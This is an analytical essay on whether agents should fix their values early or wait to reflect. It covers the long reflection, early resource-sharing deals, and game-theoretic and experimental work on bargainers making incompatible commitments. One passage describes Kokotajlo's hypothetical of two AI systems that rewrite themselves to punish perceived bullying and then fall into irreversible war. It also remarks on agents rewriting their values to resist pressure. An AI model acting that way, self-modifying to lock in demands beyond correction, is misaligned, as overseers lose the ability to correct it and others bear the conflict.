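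In simple cases, most people want their later opinions to count. A reader commenting on Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026) describes a high-school student who wants to be a doctor to make their parents proud. After more than ten years of training, the new doctor discovers within a month that they hate the work. It would have been odd for the student to say at the outset that this later opinion wouldn't count. But the doctor mainly learned what the job is like. It is harder to say what authority a later opinion has when the process that produced it also changed what the person cares about.

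Dai's post gives reasons to distrust that process. Dai argues that more time to think may not be enough, because humans are bad at philosophy, overconfident about their ability, and easy to manipulate with flattery or plausible-sounding arguments. The same commenter adds that the result could depend on the order in which someone reads, because everything they learn frames what they learn next. If Paul would come to love forests after reading ecology first, but would stick with cattle after reading economics first, there is no single probability that reflection would overturn his values. He would have to average over the ways of reflecting that he considers legitimate.

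The commenter suggests that a way of reflecting could lead Paul astray even if he fully endorses it. Similarly, someone factoring a 2048-bit number might run the best available method for a century, find only the factors 2 and 7, and wrongly conclude that what remains is prime. Another reader objects that a number has its prime factors whatever method anyone uses. If people partly create their values by reflecting, there may be no hidden answer to miss. On that view, reflection that Paul endorses can't fail in the same way, but he still has to decide what he endorses, and two reasonable choices might lead him to different values.

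An agent that thinks reflection can go wrong may see early commitment as protection. Suppose reflection would rightly overturn Paul's values with probability π but corrupt them with probability κ. Resources spent on the corrupted aims would have only a fraction v of their proper worth. On average, committing now loses π(1 − w), while reflecting loses κ(1 − v). When r is 0.9, committing loses 0.1, so reflection would be no better than commitment if it had a 10% chance of leaving Paul with wholly worthless aims (v = 0). When r is 0.6, that chance would have to be 40%.

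These probabilities are hard for Paul himself to estimate, because a corrupted Paul would endorse his new values as warmly as an improved Paul would. And if we described the two futures to Paul today, he might be appalled by both.

An agent can protect itself without fixing everything, however. Ruth might worry that during her year of reading she will fall in with a sect and sign the land over to it. She could make that one outcome impossible and still keep both the forest and the hospital as options. Kreps's theory can't explain why she would do this, because it assumes that a larger set of options is never worse than a smaller one. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extends the theory to agents who sometimes prefer to commit. Such an agent can keep options open for some of the people it might become and rule out options that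 others would choose.

The commenter on Dai's post tentatively suggests a restriction of this sort for society as a whole. People could commit in advance not to stray too far from the values of humanity in 2026, on the grounds that if almost everyone came to want something that people in 2026 would hate, a runaway ideology would probably be to blame. But the commenter acknowledges that past civilisations that had done the same would probably have locked in the rule that wives must obey their husbands. A broad restriction blocks improvement as well as corruption, so the argument from protection works best for narrow restrictions. That argument also gives no reason to demand a 70% share.

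### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill argue that humanity is in Ruth's position. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposes that once humanity is safe from extinction and comparable disasters, it should take its time to work out what it wants before doing anything large-scale and irreversible, such as reshaping other star systems. Ord and MacAskill call this period the long reflection.

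MacAskill's case for reflecting first, in interviews that MichaelA (2020) collects in *Quotes about the long reflection*, begins with past moral mistakes. Aristotle was brilliant and took morality very seriously, yet he thought slavery was justified because it allowed some people to live well. MacAskill concludes that people today are probably making errors just as deep. If civilisation could last for billions of years, spending 10,000 of them working out what is valuable would use at most 0.001% of the time available. MacAskill also thinks it would be reckless to tell obedient AI systems to find out what is right and then do it, because that would close off too many options.

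This is good evidence that values change a great deal, and so that π could be high, but weaker evidence that reflection improves them. We judge Aristotle by our own standards, and any society that had changed its mind would think its ancestors were mistaken. People who are confident that abolishing slavery was progress, as nearly everyone now is, can still use the history as MacAskill does. It will be less persuasive to someone like the version of Paul who gives his future opinions no authority.

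*For A Deep Reflection* answers a common worry by arguing that the case for reflection doesn't depend on objective moral truth. People can believe that careful thought would help them make the universe more beautiful without thinking that beauty is objective. The essay also predicts that AI will speed up reflection, so that a few years might bring more progress than humans could make in a thousand. MacAskill has moved in a similar direction. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026) treats the long reflection as one version of "viatopia", MacAskill's name for a society on track for a near-best future even if its people don't yet know what that future is. In a footnote, MacAskill says that the reflection might not need to last long in calendar time.

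Critics reply that people could die out while they are still thinking. Even if the yearly risk of extinction were only one in 10,000, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 years. That is why Ord wants humanity to make itself safe before it starts the reflection. But *Long reflection*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum wiki, reports that Felix Stocker and Robin Hanson object that making humanity that safe would itself require some of the momentous decisions the reflection was meant to inform. If so, safety and reflection can't be cleanly separated into two stages.

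Ord responded to some of this in the comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction*. Ord admits that the two stages are a simplification, but still thinks people should deal with the current emergencies before reflecting at length. Ord also says Hanson attacks a straw man, since neither Ord nor MacAskill proposed banning all new technology until the reflection was over. They would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, until people were sure the risk was low or unavoidable. This version is easier to defend, but it still requires every country and company to hold back from those steps for as long as the reflection lasts, which Ord thinks should ideally be thousands of years.

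Another objection, from a reader of *For A Deep Reflection*, is that every step of an argument might contain an error, so a long chain of reasoning becomes unreliable unless people check it against the world. If each step is 95% reliable, an argument with 20 steps is sound only about 36% of the time. The reader would prefer to reflect while expanding into space. Ord, though, wants to continue the messy mixture of philosophy, politics, religion and civil society that has improved morality over the past few thousand years, rather than have people reason in isolation. Ord is also wary of giving this process a formal structure.

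Dai is less hopeful than Ord about where that mixture would lead, because humanity might adopt bad values early and never escape them, or stop reflecting too soon out of overconfidence. Ord regards Dai's proposal, a long effort to correct human flaws, as part of the long reflection rather than a rival to it, and expects people to fall into any traps slowly enough to notice them. Neither has much evidence about how often a whole civilisation goes wrong in this way.

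Lukas Gloor, in another essay that MichaelA quotes, thinks people give option value too much weight. Gloor is responding to the argument that preventing extinction is good on almost any moral view, since wiser descendants can decide later whether to fill space with life. He replies that wise and careful descendants would avoid most of the terrible futures anyway. He worries about futures in which things go wrong and such people have lost control, because nobody could use the option then.

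The same reasoning applies to a single agent. If an agent that waits has a probability s of still controlling its resources when it finishes reflecting, and gets nothing otherwise, then waiting is worth s and committing now is worth r. Waiting is better when s is greater than r, so the agent needs more than a 90% chance of keeping control if r is 0.9, but only more than 60% if r is 0.6. Ord estimates that humanity could wait for up to millions of years before losing an appreciable fraction of what it might achieve, but that assumes nobody else is trying to take its resources.

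### Deals that both sides can make only while they are uncertain

Ruth does have somebody else to deal with, and if she waits she may miss a bargain that would have suited both sides. In a Forethought essay on early agreements, Fin Moorhouse works out how much the United States and China might gain by agreeing to share future resources before either pulls ahead.

Suppose each country has an even chance of gaining a decisive lead. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser would be left with 1. Both value resources logarithmically, so going from 10 units to 100 is as good as going from 100 to 1,000. Using base-10 logarithms, the expected utility of the race is

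0.5 × log(10,000) + 0.5 × log(1) = 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.

A guaranteed 100 units also has a utility of 2, so each country would regard the race as no better than 100 units for certain. If they agreed to an even split, each could have 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

Once one country has won, it has no selfish reason to share. Even before that, the room for a deal shrinks as the odds become lopsided. In the table, each country's minimum is the guaranteed amount it would find just as good as racing, and the surplus is what remains of the 10,000 units after both receive their minimum.

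| Chance that the US wins | US minimum | China's minimum | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Moorhouse proves that the expected surplus can only fall or stay the same as time passes, whatever the odds are now. Two rational countries with the same information can't expect the odds to move in a particular direction, since they would already have adjusted the odds to match. But the odds will move, and because the surplus falls faster the further they get from even, a move away from even lowers it more than an equal move back would raise it. If the chance now is 50% and next year it will be either 90% or 10%, waiting for the news reduces the surplus from 9,800 to 6,016.

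That overstates the loss from waiting. The surplus falls mainly because the leading country's minimum has risen, and a late deal still divides all 10,000 units. Suppose the two countries wait until the odds are 90 to 10 and then share the surplus equally. The leader gets about 6,990 units and the other gets about 3,010. Neither knows today which country will lead, so each should value that prospect as highly as a guaranteed 4,590 units, about 8% less than the 5,000 it could have now. If they wait until the odds are 99 to 1, the figure drops to about 2,050, and if they wait until the race is over, it is 100. So the two sides could reflect at length without losing much, as long as they can tell when the race is nearly decided and can still enforce a deal then.

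The gain also depends on the country valuing resources logarithmically. To a country that valued every unit equally, an even chance of 10,000 or 1 would be worth 5,000.5 units, slightly more than the even split. Moorhouse notes that people with impartial moral aims may value resources more like this, so they would have less to gain from this kind of insurance and might prefer to sell it to others.

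Deals like these are also made early, but they differ from Paul's contract. Paul gained only what Ruth lost, while the even split improves both countries' prospects by their own standards. The split settles only how much each country gets. Both could go on arguing for a century about what to do with their 5,000 units, so they wouldn't lose π(1 − w) by signing. Since the deal needs both signatures, neither can gain by signing first. It also needs some way to bind both sides, because whichever country pulled ahead would be tempted to break it. Moorhouse suggests AI systems that would enforce the terms even against the country that built them.

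Some deals even require the parties' moral questions to be unsettled. Moorhouse imagines that Ava and Ben each expect to have 50 units of resources. Totalism has a 10% chance of turning out to be correct, in which case Ava thinks each unit could do 100 times as much good. Ben values resources equally either way. So Ben promises Ava all 50 of his units if totalism is correct, and Ava promises Ben 6 of hers if it isn't. Ben's expected holdings rise from 50 to 50.4 units, and the good Ava expects to do rises from 545 to about 1,040.

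They have to agree before they know the answer, because afterwards one of them would be giving something away for nothing. Ava can agree without fixing her values, since the agreement gives her more to spend if reflection shows that spending matters more. Finding a judge is difficult, because moral arguments rarely end in a verdict that everyone accepts. Moorhouse thinks a future AI model that both parties trusted might serve as one.

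### Deciding before anyone is ready

The main objection Forethought considers is that people would be making enormous decisions before they were wise enough to do so. Some regret is harmless. A homeowner whose house never burns down might regret buying insurance, but buying it may still have been sensible. The worrying case is someone who later realises that their reasoning was bad at the time, for instance because they sold their claim to future resources without considering everything they might want those resources for.

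In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen an equal number of vouchers for shares of the national wealth. Most people, struggling with hyperinflation and knowing little about share markets, sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums. Although all of those sales were voluntary, a small number of insiders ended up with most of the wealth. Moorhouse discusses several safeguards, such as a cap on how much anyone can stake, and concludes that allowing some early deals would be better than allowing none.

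The objection is more serious for some deals than for others. A country that signs an even split at even odds, and then decides on reflection that every unit is equally valuable, has given up an expected half a unit out of 5,000. If the same country had signed when it had a 90% chance of winning, it would have given up an expected 9,000 units for 5,000. The deal would have seemed acceptable at the time because 5,000 is above the country's minimum of 3,981, but that minimum depended on a view about the value of resources that it hadn't finished examining. A country that is unsure how much it will want is therefore safest signing when the odds are close to even, which is also when the surplus is largest.

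## What happens when both sides commit?

Suppose Ruth had signed a contract like Paul's on the same morning, so that accepting less than 70% of the estate would ruin her too. The heirs now claim 140% of the estate between them, so they can't reach an agreement, and the court fight uses up the whole estate. Either of them would have been better off with 30%, or even 1%.

Ruth didn't know about Paul's contract when she signed hers, but economists have found that the same thing can happen to bargainers who understand the game perfectly and predict each other's strategies correctly. How often it happens depends mostly on how commitments fail.

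### Gambling that the other side will be free to yield

Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) gave the first formal analysis of Schelling's tactic. In its model, two bargainers announce demands before they know how much they would lose by backing down. For example, a union leader who promises the members a 5% raise may find a month later that they have forgotten the promise, or that they would vote out anyone who came back with 4.9%. If the demands are incompatible, each bargainer learns how much it would lose by backing down, but not how much the other would, and then either sticks to its demand or backs down.

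In *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, Dutta (2011) reworks this model to make it easy to calculate. Backing down carries a penalty larger than the whole pie with probability q, and no penalty otherwise. If both sides back down from equal demands, each gets half. In one equilibrium, each side demands (1 + q)/2 of the pie and backs down only if there is no penalty.

With q = 0.5, each demands 0.75. Suppose Ruth finds that she can back down without penalty. If she sticks to her demand, she gets 0.75 when Paul backs down and nothing when he doesn't, which averages 0.375. If she backs down, she gets 0.25 when Paul sticks to his demand and 0.5 when he backs down too, which also averages 0.375, so she may as well back down. The talks fail only when the penalty for backing down is too high for both of them, which happens with probability q², or 25%.

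Ruth could have avoided this risk by asking for 0.25 at the start, which is all that Paul's demand leaves. But 0.25 is less than the 0.375 she expects from the gamble. The gamble is still better for her when the talks are much more likely to fail. With q = 0.9, each demands 0.95, the talks fail 81% of the time, and each expects only 0.095, but that is more than the 0.05 Ruth would have got by giving way at the start.

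Dutta shows that it can't be an equilibrium for both sides to demand half when commitments are weak (q below 0.5), and that every equilibrium then involves some risk of breakdown. A bargainer who asks for more than half wins if it alone can't retreat, which has probability q(1 − q), and loses everything if neither can, which has probability q². With q = 0.3, those chances are 21% and 9%, so the risk is small.

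### Cheap attempts that sometimes succeed

Crawford's bargainers don't know each other's costs, and such private information is a well-known reason negotiations can fail. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, showed that they can also fail without it. In their model, each party can pay a small cost c to attempt a commitment, which succeeds with probability q. If only one party is bound, it gets its demand and the other takes what is left. If both are bound to incompatible demands, they get nothing. If neither is bound, they receive a fixed division, which we can take to be an even split.

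A party should not give up anything to commit to demanding half the pie or less, because it would do at least as well by waiting and would give up nothing. If both sides therefore commit only to demands above half, any two successful commitments are incompatible. The size of a party's demand then matters only when its rival is free to yield, and a free rival will accept any demand. So a party that commits at all should demand the whole pie.

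Pei (2025) formalizes this last step in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*. Instead of demanding 0.8, a party could demand everything with probability 0.8 and otherwise wait. Against a rival not bound by a commitment, and ignoring the cost of committing, this gamble yields 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 on average if the party's commitment holds, compared with 0.8 from the fixed demand. The gamble does no worse against a bound rival, and it reduces the expected cost of committing by a fifth.

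Whether to attempt a commitment at all depends on the average payoffs. The table gives Ruth's, with c = 0.01.

| | Paul waits | Paul attempts |
|---|---|---|
| **q = 0.5, Ruth waits** | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| **q = 0.5, Ruth attempts** | 0.74 | 0.365 |
| **q = 0.9, Ruth waits** | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| **q = 0.9, Ruth attempts** | 0.94 | 0.085 |

In every case, Ruth does better by attempting to commit. If Paul's attempt succeeds, he takes everything whether or not she is bound, so trying lowers her payoff by only 0.01. If his attempt fails, binding herself raises her share from a half to the whole. When Paul attempts, her expected gain from attempting too is q(1 − q)/2 − c, which is positive if c is small enough.

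Paul reasons the same way, so both try to commit, and negotiations break down if both succeed. The probability of breakdown is again q², which is 25% when q is 0.5 and 81% when q is 0.9. When q is 0.9, each expects to get 0.085 of a pie that they could have split evenly. The game has changed from Chicken to a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each party has a reason to try to commit whatever the other does.

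This result depends heavily on the size of the demands. If Paul demands everything, Ruth has nothing to lose from a collision. Suppose instead that nobody could demand more than 0.7. If Paul were bound and Ruth were free, she would get 0.3, which she would lose in a collision. If we ignore c, attempting is then the best reply to an attempt only if q is below 0.4, the same threshold as in the demand game with a 0.7 holdout. When q is 0.9, Ruth would prefer attempting only if demands exceeded 0.95.

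Paul might therefore like to demand only 0.7, so that Ruth has a reason to wait. But she chooses before she sees his demand, and she can work out that if he expected her to wait, he would do better to demand everything. A rival who would reject anything under 0.3 would force him to stop at 0.7, but Ellingsen and Miettinen's bargainers never reject a share above zero.

### Commitments that never fail

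If attempts to commit are certain to succeed, Ruth's best reply changes. When Paul is sure to be bound to demanding the whole pie, she gets nothing by waiting and loses c by committing, so she waits. Ellingsen and Miettinen find that three outcomes remain possible in this case. In two of them, one party takes everything while the other waits. In the third, conflict is highly probable.

In the third outcome, each party commits just often enough to leave the other indifferent between committing and waiting. With an even split as the fallback, that probability is 1 − 2c. If c is 0.01, each commits 98% of the time, they collide 96% of the time, and each gets 0.01 on average. Lowering c, the penalty for committing, makes the outcome worse, and at 0.001 they collide 99.6% of the time.

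Nearly perfect commitments work like perfect ones. If c is 0.01, attempting is the best reply to an attempt only while q is between about 2% and 98%. Above 98%, the game is Chicken again and has peaceful equilibria in which one side waits. So two bargainers who can bind themselves very reliably won't necessarily collide, but they need a way to decide which of them gets nothing. When one visibly moves first, the order of moves decides this. When they choose at the same time, each may expect the other to wait.

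### When a bigger demand makes a weaker commitment

In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, an attempt to commit to getting the whole pie is as likely to succeed as an attempt to commit to getting 60% of it. This is often unrealistic, because a greedy demand can give the other side more reason to hold firm, as it does in Dutta's model of concession costs.

In Dutta's 2011 paper, as in Crawford's model, each side can choose whether to back down, but here both sides learn the costs before choosing. One example is the Indian activist Anna Hazare's campaign for a tougher anti-corruption law. When Hazare and the government made incompatible demands, nobody knew which way public opinion would go. Rallies, polls and news reports soon made it obvious that Hazare would lose a huge following by retreating, while the government had less to lose, and the government backed down.

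Suppose either party would lose the same amount, k, by backing down, where k can range from zero to more than the whole pie. Paul demands 0.8 of the pie and Ruth demands 0.6. If Paul backs down, he gets 0.4 − k, and if Ruth backs down, she gets 0.2 − k. When k is above 0.4, backing down would leave either of them with a net loss, so neither does. When k is between 0.2 and 0.4, only Paul would still gain by backing down, so he does. When k is below 0.2, either would gain by backing down, but each would prefer that the other did.

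If both see k exactly, the game doesn't determine who gives way in this last range, but it does if they see k with a little noise. Suppose Paul sees a value just under 0.2. Ruth may have seen one just over 0.2, in which case she will certainly stick, so he had better give way. Ruth can work this out, so she also sticks at slightly lower values of k, which gives Paul a reason to give way at those values. The same reasoning repeats all the way down to zero. Whenever either of them gives way, it is Paul, who asked for more.

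But in that case he should never have demanded 0.8. He could have asked for 0.4 at the start and got it without losing k. If the two demands had been equally large, each party would have wanted to ask for slightly less than the other, so that the other would retreat. Dutta proves that when the noise is small and nobody randomises over demands, incompatible demands never occur in equilibrium. There is then no risk of breakdown, even though both parties can still attempt commitments and neither knows in advance how much it would lose by retreating.

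The result depends on intermediate costs being possible. If backing down costs either nothing or more than the pie, bargaining can break down again even when both parties face the same cost. In one equilibrium, Paul never backs down, Ruth backs down only when doing so costs nothing, and both demand everything. Ruth gains nothing by asking for less, because a smaller demand wouldn't make Paul more likely to back down. When the two costs are independent, Dutta can rule out breakdown only if high costs are likely enough.

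An agent has more to fear from a rival whose cost of backing down is all-or-nothing, because such costs allow bargaining to break down. Paul's contract imposes this kind of cost, since it would ruin him as surely for accepting 69% of the estate as for accepting 5%. Someone who merely hates to give ground, and hates it more in some circumstances than in others, is closer to the case in which demands become compatible. An agent that rewrote its own values to be immune to pressure would presumably choose the all-or-nothing kind of commitment.

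### Red lines that few people believe

Very weak commitments seem to do little harm. On 15 May 2015, the Greek prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, promised there was no chance his government would back down on pensions and labour law. Two months later he accepted an 86 billion euro rescue package on terms that crossed almost all of his red lines. In *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, Tatur asks why anyone would make such commitments when most observers expect them to fade.

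In Tatur's model, each party's commitment takes hold only with a small probability ε, and the other side can't see whether it has. If neither commitment takes hold and both parties compromise, they settle between their opening demands, for example at the midpoint, so each has a reason to start high. In the models of Crawford and of Ellingsen and Miettinen, by contrast, two parties who both back down get a division that was fixed in advance.

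However, a party can't start with a very high demand. Suppose ε is 0.05 and each party asks for 52.5% of the pie. A party that is free to compromise gets half if the other side compromises and 47.5% if the other side is bound, or 49.9% on average. If it insists on its demand, it gets 52.5% with probability 0.95, which is also 49.9% on average. If the demands were any further apart, a party would get more by insisting than by compromising. So the opening demands are only slightly incompatible, and the talks fail only when both commitments take hold, which happens one time in 400.

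As ε shrinks, the outcome approaches the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over no agreement. If both parties value the pie in proportion to their share, and one party's commitments are three times as likely to take hold as the other's, that party gets three quarters of the pie. So even commitments that almost always fail can give a party a lot of leverage, at very little risk, if its rival's are even less likely to take hold.

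### When bargaining continues

In the cases so far, incompatible commitments have destroyed the whole pie. If the parties can keep negotiating, such commitments may only delay agreement. This happens in Ellingsen and Miettinen's 2014 model, where commitments persist until they decay, rather than lapsing after every round as in Miettinen and Perea's model.

Suppose Paul and Ruth have both committed to taking everything, and each commitment has a 10% chance of lapsing in any round. Once either commitment lapses, the person who made it can yield. The chance of at least one lapse is 19% per round, so they would wait about five rounds on average. If the pie loses 5% of its value each round, the delay destroys about 22% of it. More durable commitments bring the outcome closer to a complete breakdown. If each had only a 1% chance of lapsing per round, the loss would be about 73%.

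In Pei's model, the parties bargain over a new pie every year, and their last division becomes the default when neither commits. A party that gives in once therefore sets a precedent against itself. One might expect this to make both parties more aggressive, because a single victory can benefit the winner for years. Pei shows that if the default moved for reasons outside the parties' control, neither would ever commit to less than the whole pie, as in the 2008 model.

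But when concessions set precedents, there are equilibria in which both parties commit to half in almost every period. A party that gave way to a demand for everything would lose most of the future pies, so it has a strong reason to commit to half. A rival who demands everything then nearly always meets that commitment, gets nothing that period, and leaves the default unchanged. Each party must still demand everything occasionally, because if neither ever did, neither would need to pay for protection and both would stop committing to half.

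The waste in these equilibria becomes negligible as the parties grow more patient and the cost of committing falls. The equilibria also don't rely on threats to destroy a large part of the pie, which the parties would want to renegotiate before carrying them out. But Pei shows only that such equilibria exist, and the same game has worse ones. For example, if one party's default share has reached the whole pie, both may keep committing to take everything and lose nearly every pie. The result also requires a long series of similar bargains, whereas an inheritance is divided only once, and control over a new technology or territory may be too.

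### More than two parties

Adding parties makes breakdown more likely if all of them have to agree. In *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, Miettinen and Vanberg (2025) study bargaining in groups such as the European Union's member states, which need everyone's consent for some decisions. In their model, every party can announce a minimum share before each round of talks, and each announcement becomes binding for that round with probability ρ. A randomly chosen party then proposes a division.

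Under unanimity, there is always an equilibrium in which everyone demands as much as possible and hopes that all the others' commitments will fail. A deal goes through only if at most one commitment holds. The table shows how this affects the talks when ρ is 0.5 and a deal loses 10% of its value with each round of delay.

| Number of parties | Chance of a deal per round | Value lost to delay |
|---|---|---|
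| 3 | 50% | 9% |
| 5 | 19% | 30% |
| 10 | 1% | 90% |

There may also be an equilibrium with no delay, in which each party commits to an equal share. A party can deviate by demanding more, hoping that another party's commitment will fail and leave some slack. Suppose there are three parties and the deviating party's own commitment holds. It loses if both other commitments also hold, which has probability ρ². It gains if at least one of them fails and it isn't the proposer, which has probability ⅔(1 − ρ²). (A proposer would have collected the slack anyway.) The gain and the loss are the same size, so equal shares are stable only if ρ is at least √(2/5), or about 63%. Miettinen and Vanberg show that this threshold rises with the number of parties.

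More reliable commitments therefore help sustain the peaceful equilibrium, but they make the aggressive one more wasteful. With three parties and ρ at 0.9, the chance of a deal in each round of the aggressive equilibrium is below 3%. The theory doesn't determine which equilibrium the parties will reach.

Negotiations don't break down if the group can go ahead without one of its members. If a cousin had inherited the estate along with Paul and Ruth, and any two of the three could agree on how to divide it, Paul's contract would have given the other two a reason to leave him out. Under majority rule, a party committed to a large share loses its place in the deal to one that will accept less, so the parties lower their demands until nobody asks for more than they could expect to get by waiting. The outcome is quick but hardly fair. With three parties and the same 10% loss per round, the proposer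 keeps 70%, gives one of the others 30%, and gives the third nothing. Two parties can't use this remedy, because neither has anyone else to make a deal with.

### Two ideas of a fair share

In all of these models, the parties know what kind of opponent they face. Kokotajlo's example in *The Commitment Races problem* drops that assumption, and neither party means to be greedy. Two AI systems think for a while about game theory, and each modifies itself to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies it. One regards any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its standard. Many years later they meet, discover the difference, and end up in an all-out war that neither can call off.

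The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. The two standards agree when the parties' situations are alike, so an example has to use unequal parties to show how they differ. Suppose the two systems must divide 100 units of energy. System A can use all of it, but system B can use only 50 units.

The Nash standard gives each system 50 units, because no other division has a higher product than 50 × 50 = 2,500. The Kalai-Smorodinsky standard gives A 66.7 units and B 33.3, so that each gets two thirds of the most it could use. If A has bound itself to the second standard and B to the first, A insists on 66.7 and B on 50, which adds up to 116.7 units, more than the 100 available. Each system regards its own claim as fair and the other's as an attempt to take 16.7 units by force.

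If the standards had been swapped, A would have asked for 50 units and B for 33.3, leaving 16.7 unclaimed. If each had picked a standard by coin toss, they would have picked the same one half the time and made incompatible demands a quarter of the time. Conflict is more likely if each system picks the standard that favors it, which is easier once it knows what it wants and how much it can use. An agent that fixes its values early may therefore be more likely to also fix a self-serving idea of fairness, although it would have to guess what its rivals will be like.

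Kokotajlo doesn't predict that AI systems will generally end up like this. He says only that the stakes justify much more effort to prevent it. He answers the objection that devastating threats and costly fights are rare among people by saying that they still happen, especially where no authority keeps order, and that some AI systems may be harder to retaliate against than any human bully. The example shows only that such a war is possible. How likely it is depends on how many standards of fairness reasonable agents might adopt and how much those standards differ in practice. If both systems could have used all the energy equally well, the two standards in the example would each have given both systems 50 units.

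### Commitment in the laboratory

Real people make incompatible commitments much less often than the bargainers in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, at least after some practice. The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Chlaß and Miettinen had pairs divide 12 euros. They compared a game in which only the responder could commit with one in which neither player could and one in which both could. In the last game, the players chose their commitments at the same time and saw each other's before the proposer made an offer. Commitments were irrevocable and always took effect.

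The subjects were 288 students in Jena, with 96 in each game. They kept the same role for 16 rounds and met a new partner in every round, so nobody could build a reputation with a particular person.

When both sides can commit, any pair of commitments that adds up to the whole pie is an equilibrium, as long as the proposer gets at least the 2 euros they would have without a deal. But a proposer who is even slightly unsure what the responder will do should not commit, and should instead match the responder's choice, as in Miettinen and Perea's model. The responder should therefore commit to 10 euros.

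Proposers did commit, and they and the responders gradually converged on the even split. By the end, nearly all commitments on both sides were for 5 or 6 euros, and in the last round the two roles' commitments did not differ significantly. The chance of agreement rose by about 2 percentage points per round on average, and in the late rounds almost every pair reached a deal in both of the games with commitment. Compared with the game in which neither side could commit, agreement was by then about 26 percentage points more likely when both could and about 21 points more likely when only the responder could.

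So the power to commit made these bargainers more peaceful. Without it, proposers made greedier demands and responders often turned them down. Chlaß and Miettinen point out that a simple taste for equal shares can't explain the difference, because the same taste ought to have restrained the proposers. They think people also care about how much freedom each side leaves the other. A responder who commits to half protects themselves from a bad offer while leaving the proposer a decent choice, and two people who both commit to half are on an equal footing. A questionnaire about moral reasoning gave this some support, since the subjects who tended to argue from equal rights were also the ones who behaved as the explanation predicts.

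The experiment doesn't test the q² result, since none of its commitments could fail. It resembles the case of certain success, where the theory allows peaceful outcomes but doesn't explain how the parties would find one. The students found one that the theory had ruled out, and an even split was an obvious option because they were dividing a sum of money. The two AI systems in Kokotajlo's example have no such exact half to choose, and they wouldn't necessarily get 16 rounds of practice with small stakes before the bargain that matters.

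Other experiments are less encouraging. Many of the pairs studied by Fischer and colleagues made incompatible demands when the second player couldn't see the first player's demand. Chen and colleagues let both sides commit, and varied whether responders learned of the proposer's commitment before making their own. According to Chlaß and Miettinen, this information made no difference to how responders committed. A driver in Chicken is supposed to swerve after seeing the other throw away the steering wheel, but seeing the proposer's commitment apparently didn't make these responders more willing to yield.

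In an earlier study, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) let one side bargain through a delegate whose incentives the other side could see. Whichever side had the delegate did better. But only one side could use one at a time, so the two sides could not commit to incompatible demands, and the study showed only the advantage Schelling had described.

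## When does the gain outweigh the loss?

A small game can illustrate how leverage, lost value and breakdown trade off against each other. Two rivals divide a pie of size 1, and each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to commit or to wait. The numbers are only illustrative, and nobody has measured them in a real dispute.

If both rivals wait, they finish reflecting and split the pie evenly. If only one commits, it takes a share d, which is worth only rd to it, where r is the fraction of value retained when an agent fixes its values early. The other takes the remaining 1 − d and puts it to its best use. If both commit, their demands clash and each gets −L. When L is zero, the clash just wastes the pie, as the court fight over the estate would. When L is positive, each side also loses something it already had.

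| Own choice | Rival waits | Rival commits |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 1/2 | 1 − d |
| **Commit** | rd | −L |

Let p be the probability that the rival commits. Committing then yields (1 − p)rd − pL on average, and waiting yields (1 − p)/2 + p(1 − d). Subtracting the second from the first shows that committing pays only if

(1 − p)(rd − 1/2) > p(1 − d + L).

The left side is the average gain over an even split from meeting a rival who has waited. The right side is the average loss from meeting one who has committed, which consists of the share 1 − d that the agent could have had, plus L.

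If rd is less than 1/2, or equivalently r < 1/(2d), the left side is negative and waiting is better whatever the rival does. This threshold for r rises as the demand shrinks, from 0.625 for a demand of 0.8 to 0.71 for 0.7 and 0.83 for 0.6. Even an agent that could take the whole pie would need an r above 0.5, because going from half to everything only doubles its share. So an agent that expects early commitment to reduce the worth of its share by more than half has no bargaining reason to commit, however easily its rival gives way.

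If Paul's r was 0.9, his contract for 70% of the estate left him 0.13 better off than an even split would have. If his r was 0.6, it left him 0.08 worse off, even though Ruth gave him everything he asked for.

By these thresholds, an agent can gain from committing early even when there is a substantial chance that reflection would overturn its values. If that would make its share worthless, the agent could still gain by demanding 0.8 as long as the chance was below 37.5%. If the share would keep half its worth, the limit rises to 75%.

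### Two equal rivals

With d = 0.8, r = 0.9 and L = 0, a lone committer gets 0.72 and the rival gets 0.2. Mutual waiting is not an equilibrium, because either side could raise its payoff from 0.5 to 0.72 by committing. The game has two equilibria in which one side commits and the other waits. Neither side would gain by switching, since the committer's payoff would fall to 0.5 and the rival's to zero. As in Chicken, nothing in the game favours either equilibrium.

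In the third equilibrium both sides randomise. Each commits just often enough to leave the other indifferent, which requires

p = (rd − 1/2)/(rd + 1/2 − d + L) = 0.22/0.42 ≈ 0.52.

Both commit about 27% of the time, and each gets about 0.34 on average, compared with 0.5 if both had waited. Together they lose 0.31 of the pie's value. Breakdown accounts for 0.27 of that and unreflected values for 0.04, so agents whose values would mostly survive reflection have more to lose from breakdown than from committing to the wrong values.

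If L is 1 instead, each commits only 15% of the time, breakdown happens 2% of the time, and each gets about 0.45. Making breakdown worse leaves both better off because both commit less often. The table gives the randomised equilibrium for other values of r, with d still at 0.8.

| r | Each commits (L = 0) | Breakdown (L = 0) | Payoff (L = 0) | Each commits (L = 1) | Breakdown (L = 1) | Payoff (L = 1) |
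|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 60% | 36% | 0.32 | 20% | 4% | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 52% | 27% | 0.34 | 15% | 2% | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 41% | 17% | 0.38 | 10% | 1% | 0.47 |
| 0.7 | 23% | 5% | 0.43 | 5% | 0.2% | 0.49 |
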